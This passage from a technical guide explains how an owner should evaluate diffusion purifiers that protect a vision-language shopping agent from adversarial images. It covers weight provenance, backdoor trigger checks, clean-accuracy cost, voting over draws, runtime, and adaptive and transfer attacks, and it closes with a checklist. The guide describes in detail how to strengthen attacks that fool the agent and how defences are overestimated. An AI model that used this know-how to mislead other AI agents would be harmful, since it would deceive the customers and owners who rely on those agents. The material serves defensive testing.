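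The matching is imprecise because it relies on only 200 unaltered pages. For example, JPEG at quality 75 appeared to lower performance on those pages more than the harsher quality 60 did. But letting the simple defences lose one more point on unaltered pages raises the best result among them only to 48.3%, so the purifier's advantage doesn't depend on an exact match. If a simple defence had done about as well, the owner could have rejected the purifier at this point.

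### Record the origin and look for triggers

Before loading the purifier, the owner should record who trained it, compare its hash with the developer's and check that the file cannot run code. A mismatched hash or an unknown trainer is reason enough to choose another model. The owner can then run the entropy test, with a threshold set on benign models for the same task. The owner should also reject the model if the result is low and unexplained. A normal result is only weak reassurance.

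Reproducing a published result also helps to check that the installation works. On 256 ImageNet photographs, the researchers measured 69.5% clean accuracy for DC, compared with a published 74.5%. With so few images, the 95% interval ran from 63.6% to 74.9% and only just included the published figure. A check this imprecise can reveal a badly broken installation but not a carefully hidden backdoor. The agent study reports no search for triggers, so anyone copying its set-up would have to add that search.

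### Measure the clean cost on the inputs that matter

The diffusion model in this study works on 256 × 256-pixel squares. DC's original procedure shrinks the whole input to that size, which lowered accuracy on the text-heavy photographs by 35.7 points. When the researchers divided each photograph into overlapping tiles at its original resolution, four-step DC lowered accuracy by 4.0 points.

The figure for shrunken photographs comes from a vote over 8 draws, and the figure for tiles comes from a vote over 20. This difference explains little of the gap, because even a single draw with tiles lowered clean accuracy by only 10.8 points. Shrinking the input destroys small details before purification begins. Squeezing a whole shop page into the square would reduce a product photo from 176 × 176 pixels to about 47 × 83. On those pages, clean accuracy fell by 16.5 points with shrinking and 3.0 with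 tiles.

The details that determine the answer may occupy only a small part of the input. The undefended agent's accuracy fell to 21.0%, about the same as guessing among five products, when the researchers blanked out the requested product's photo, but stayed at 93.5% when they blanked out another product's photo. Purifying only the product photos reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, so the accuracy loss on clean inputs also came from those photos.

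An owner should therefore test the purifier on the agent's actual task, including many inputs with small text or small objects if the system will need to recognise them. The damage might not show up in a score for general picture quality. At a limit of 5 points, the version that shrinks its input fails on both tasks.

### Fix how draws become an answer

A purifier's answers vary from draw to draw, so the readout is part of the defence. On TextVQA, four-step DC lowered the score by an average of 10.8 points when each answer came from one draw and 4.0 points when it came from a vote over 20 draws. The researchers chose each readout by its accuracy on unaltered inputs and kept it fixed for the attacks.

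The readout also determines how much an attacker gains by submitting an image repeatedly. If an image fools the system with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If an attack image has a probability p = 0.1 of getting past the defence each time it is independently purified, the chance that it gets past at least once in N = 10 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A test that purifies each image once would record this image as safe nine times out of ten.

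Voting can greatly reduce this risk. With two possible answers, a vote over nine draws is wrong when at least five draws are wrong. If each draw is wrong with probability e, the probability of a wrong vote is

Σ C(9, k) · eᵏ · (1 − e)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k draws are wrong. The table shows how this affects a single submission and ten repeated ones:

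| Wrong answers per draw | At least one error in ten attempts, one draw each | Error in one vote over nine draws | At least one error in ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 97% | 10% | 65% |
| 40% | 99% | 27% | 95% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 73% | Over 99.9% |

Voting almost eliminates the danger from an image that fools one draw in ten, but it increases the danger from an image that fools most draws, because the wrong answer then has the majority. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the errors are spread out. A targeted attack pushes most errors towards one product, so the correct product again needs about half the votes to win.

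Du and colleagues observed the same effect with a purifier on CIFAR-10. Averaging 50 draws instead of using one raised clean accuracy from 82.6% to 90.8%, but lowered robust accuracy from 41.6% to 35.5% under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. Under an ℓ2 attack of 0.5, which caused fewer misclassifications, averaging raised robust accuracy from 64.7% to 68.2%. A supplier who quoted 90.8% clean accuracy and 41.6% robust accuracy would be combining a result from the 50-draw system with one from the single-draw system.

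Kassis and colleagues argue that a single draw overstates robustness, while counting any failure among several draws understates it. The owner should therefore use the deployed readout and report separately how often an attacker succeeds within the permitted number of attempts. If the owner changes the readout after seeing the attack results, the test is no longer valid, and the attacker needs a new chance to adapt.

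### Multiply the running time by the number of draws

One draw on a TextVQA photograph took 63.70 seconds with the 200-step purifier and 1.41 seconds with the four-step version, on Nvidia H100 processors. On a shop page, the times were 45.57 and 1.05 seconds. The table assumes that the draws run one after another:

| Task and readout | 200 steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Text photograph, one draw | 64 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
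| Text photograph, vote over 20 draws | 21 minutes | 28 seconds |
| Shop page, average of 4 draws | 3 minutes | 4.2 seconds |

Running the draws in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. At 28 seconds each, 100,000 text photographs a day would need about 33 processors, and the 200-step version would need nearly 1,500.

The extra steps helped little in this study. Both versions lost 3.0 points on unaltered shop pages, and on text their losses with single draws were within a point of each other. With a 10-second limit, four-step DC is fast enough for the shop. For text photographs, it would need parallel processors or fewer draws, and fewer draws would increase the loss on unaltered photographs.

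### Attack the complete system

The 85.0% result assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recommends testing against such attackers only as a sanity check. The researchers defeated all 13 defences they examined, even though nearly all the papers proposing them had included adaptive attacks. Those attacks often reused methods that had worked on earlier defences without adapting them to the new one.

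One of the 13 defences mixed each input with other images at random. Its designers ran several weak attacks and averaged the resulting images, which left about 57% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at each step, which reduced robust accuracy to 43.9%. The classifier scored 42.5% without the defence, so almost all the apparent protection disappeared. When an adaptive attack does little better than one unaware of the defence, Tramèr and colleagues take this as a warning that the adaptive attack is poorly designed.

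*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) covers defences that adjust the input or the model while the model is running. It recommends testing them with a combination of attacks transferred from the undefended model, attacks that use only the system's outputs, and gradient attacks on the full defence. Two of its cases show why a single test is not enough.

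In one evaluation, the defence's designers used transferred images, which AutoAttack had generated against the original classifier. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when an attack fails, so many of the attack images were unaltered, and the defence scored 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues transferred the most damaging images found, including those that had not fooled the original classifier, the score fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% that the classifier scored without the defence.

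The other defence raised the classifier's confidence in the answer it had already chosen. This disrupted attacks that relied on confidence scores, and its designers reported 79.2% robust accuracy. Under an attack that used only the final labels, robust accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

The agent study also ran an adaptive attack on four-step DC. In each of 60 rounds, the attacker computed gradients through every denoising step and averaged them over two random draws. The attacker tried both pixel-by-pixel and smooth changes on each page, and the page's score used the most damaging attack. The table compares the purifiers with simple defences on 60 shop pages. The unaware attacker's results now include every prepared attack, not just those designed to survive website processing.

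| Defence | Clean cost, points | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most 28.3% | Not reported |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, 16 levels | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion with one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Four-step DC | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Four-step DC with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

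Four-step DC remains much better than JPEG, but the agent still gets more than 40% of attacked pages wrong. The version with more noise does far better, but loses 2.3 more points of performance on clean pages. The undefended agent was not tested against the longer adaptive attack, so the 8.3% for JPEG does not mean that compression harmed the agent.

All the accuracies under adaptive attack are upper limits. On 20 pages, running three times as many rounds and adding a restart cut the fixed-noise purifier's accuracy from 95.0% to 80.0%, so its 50.8% on the full set is probably too high. Four-step DC fell only from 97.5% to 95.0% in the same check. But 97.5% is so far above its 57.5% on all 60 pages that the check must have used easier pages or left out part of the main attack, so it is a poor guide to how much further the 57.5% might fall. The study reports no such check for the version with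 more noise.

The researchers also tried larger changes on ten pages, and four-step DC kept 30.0% accuracy even at 128 brightness levels. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. A tester can therefore check the attack by raising the limit until accuracy reaches zero. If it never does, the attack is faulty and the owner should not count its result in the purifier's favour.

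The prepared attacks in the study were made using the undefended agent, so a full evaluation would also include the transfer test described earlier, in which attacks are prepared on a similar public purifier.

Testing the parts separately can show whether a complicated purifier works better than a simpler one. When the researchers removed DC's mask, which decides where to add more noise, accuracy against unaware attackers fell by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 9.2 to a gain of 1.7. Another purifier, SSNI, which estimates how much noise each input needs, kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level that lost the same accuracy on clean images kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate barely changed when a photo contained a smooth attack, so it added too little noise.

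### Report intervals and test on new inputs

With 60 pages, the 95% interval for four-step DC under the adaptive attack runs from 45.0% to 70.0%. Only its upper end reaches the owner's 70% minimum, so this version fails. The version with more noise passes, with an interval from 70.8% to 90.0%. However, the interval for its 5.3-point drop on clean pages runs from 1.5 to 9.3 points, which is too wide to show whether the drop is within the 5-point limit. Narrowing that interval to about 2 points either side would take roughly 760 pages instead of 200.

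The owner may have good reasons to raise the clean-cost limit to 6 points after seeing these results, but should record the change and confirm the result on pages that were not used to make that choice.

The study kept such a set. On 1,000 new text photographs, four-step DC lowered clean accuracy by 5.9 points instead of 4.0, which would put it over the limit. On new shop pages, it kept 83.2% accuracy against unaware attackers, compared with at most 44.0% for the matched simple defences, so that advantage remained.

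Small differences in scores deserve little weight. Four-step DC scored 85.0% against the three attacks designed to survive website processing and 87.5% against a set of eight that included the same three. Adding attacks cannot raise the true worst-case score, so the increase probably comes from the purifier's random noise. The intervals cover only sampling error, not the possibility of a stronger attack that nobody has tried.

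### Compare the alternatives

Adversarial training is the first alternative to consider for an ordinary image classifier that the owner can retrain. In the CIFAR-10 tests discussed earlier, the best adversarially trained classifier resisted attacks better than DiffPure. It needs only one pass per image and uses no random noise, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same image. The owner loses some accuracy on clean images and has to pay for the training, which could be expensive for a large vision-language model. The agent study did not test adversarial training.

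Adding a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier may not help. Croce and colleagues tested five run-time defences on top of such classifiers. Four lowered robust accuracy and the fifth made no difference. One of the four took 407 times as long as the classifier alone and reduced robust accuracy from 59.4% to 58.4%. These defences predate most current diffusion purifiers, but it is still necessary to compare the purifier and classifier together with the trained classifier alone.

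A simple transformation is fast and has no weights where an attacker could hide a backdoor. It may be enough against ordinary attacks that nobody has adapted to it, but the agent results give little reason to rely on it against a determined attacker.

Adding no defence can also be reasonable if attacks are rare. Let q be the share of pages that contain an attack. Four-step DC loses 3.0 points on the other pages and gains at least 29.2 points on attacked ones (57.5% instead of at most 28.3%). It breaks even when

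(1 − q) · 3.0 = q · 29.2

which gives q ≈ 0.09. If every mistake costs the same, the purifier is sure to pay off only when more than about 9% of pages contain an attack. If a mistake caused by an attacker costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the figure falls to about 1%. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the purifier and assumes that the 57.5% holds up against stronger attacks.

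Under the invented limits, the shop's owner should not adopt either version of four-step DC yet. The standard version is too easy to attack, and the version with more noise needs to be tested on more clean inputs and against a longer adaptive attack. Meanwhile, the owner could limit what a fooled agent can do, for example by asking the customer to confirm each purchase.

### Repeat the tests after changes

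A result applies only to the exact system tested. In the agent study, even the overlap between tiles affected accuracy. Against unaware attackers, accuracy was 85.0% to 87.5% when a new tile started every 224 or 256 pixels, but 74.2% when one started every 128 pixels. A developer might increase the overlap in this way simply to remove visible seams.

Replacing the agent's model can matter just as much. With the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shrinking text photographs before purification cost 58.8 points instead of 35.7.

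The purifier's training data also has to suit the input. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a purifier trained on photographs of food. Compared with a purifier trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 82.8%, and robust accuracy fell from 35.5% to 7.7%. An owner who started using the system on a new kind of image and checked only clean accuracy would miss the larger drop in robust accuracy.

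If the diffusion model gets new weights, the owner should repeat the full evaluation, starting with where the weights came from. After a change to the software, image size, compression, number of steps or protected model, the owner should at least repeat the clean test and run a direct attack on the new system. Replaying saved attack images is a quick first check, but the images may fail only because they were made for the old version.

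### The evaluation on one page

| Check | Evidence required | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and attacker | Attack budget, goal, knowledge and permitted attempts; limits on clean cost, robust accuracy and time | The supplier tested only a weaker attacker than the owner expects |
| Existing system | Accuracy with and without attacks, including normal image processing | The system already meets the limits without a purifier |
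| Simple defences | Several strengths, compared at matched clean cost against unaware and adaptive attackers | A simple defence does about as well |
| Origin | Matching hash or signature, safe file format, records of training and fine-tuning | Unknown trainer, mismatched hash or unexplained changes |
| Hidden triggers | Entropy test set on benign models; comparison with a trusted purifier | Unexplained low entropy, or one pattern that defeats only this purifier on many images |
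| Clean cost | The owner's own inputs at deployed resolution, with the deployed readout | Clean cost above the limit |
| Readout | Number of draws and rule for combining them, fixed before the attacks | Clean and robust accuracy come from different readouts |
| Running time | Seconds per draw multiplied by draws per answer, on the deployed hardware | Answers too slow or too expensive |
| Direct attack | Full gradients averaged over draws, smooth changes, longer runs and larger budgets | Accuracy below the limit, or an attack too weak to test the claim |
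| Transferred attack | Images prepared on a similar public purifier and submitted unchanged | Accuracy below the limit |
| Repeated attempts | Success rate within the permitted number of submissions | An attacker can succeed by resubmitting and the owner cannot limit attempts |
| Noise and refusals, for certified systems | Checks on the random numbers; refusal rate under attack; capacity of the fallback | Noise that does not match the certificate, or a fallback that cannot cope |
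| Uncertainty | 95% intervals and a final test on new inputs | The results still do not clearly meet the limits after more testing |
| Later changes | Record of every change and the tests repeated after it | A changed system goes into use untested |
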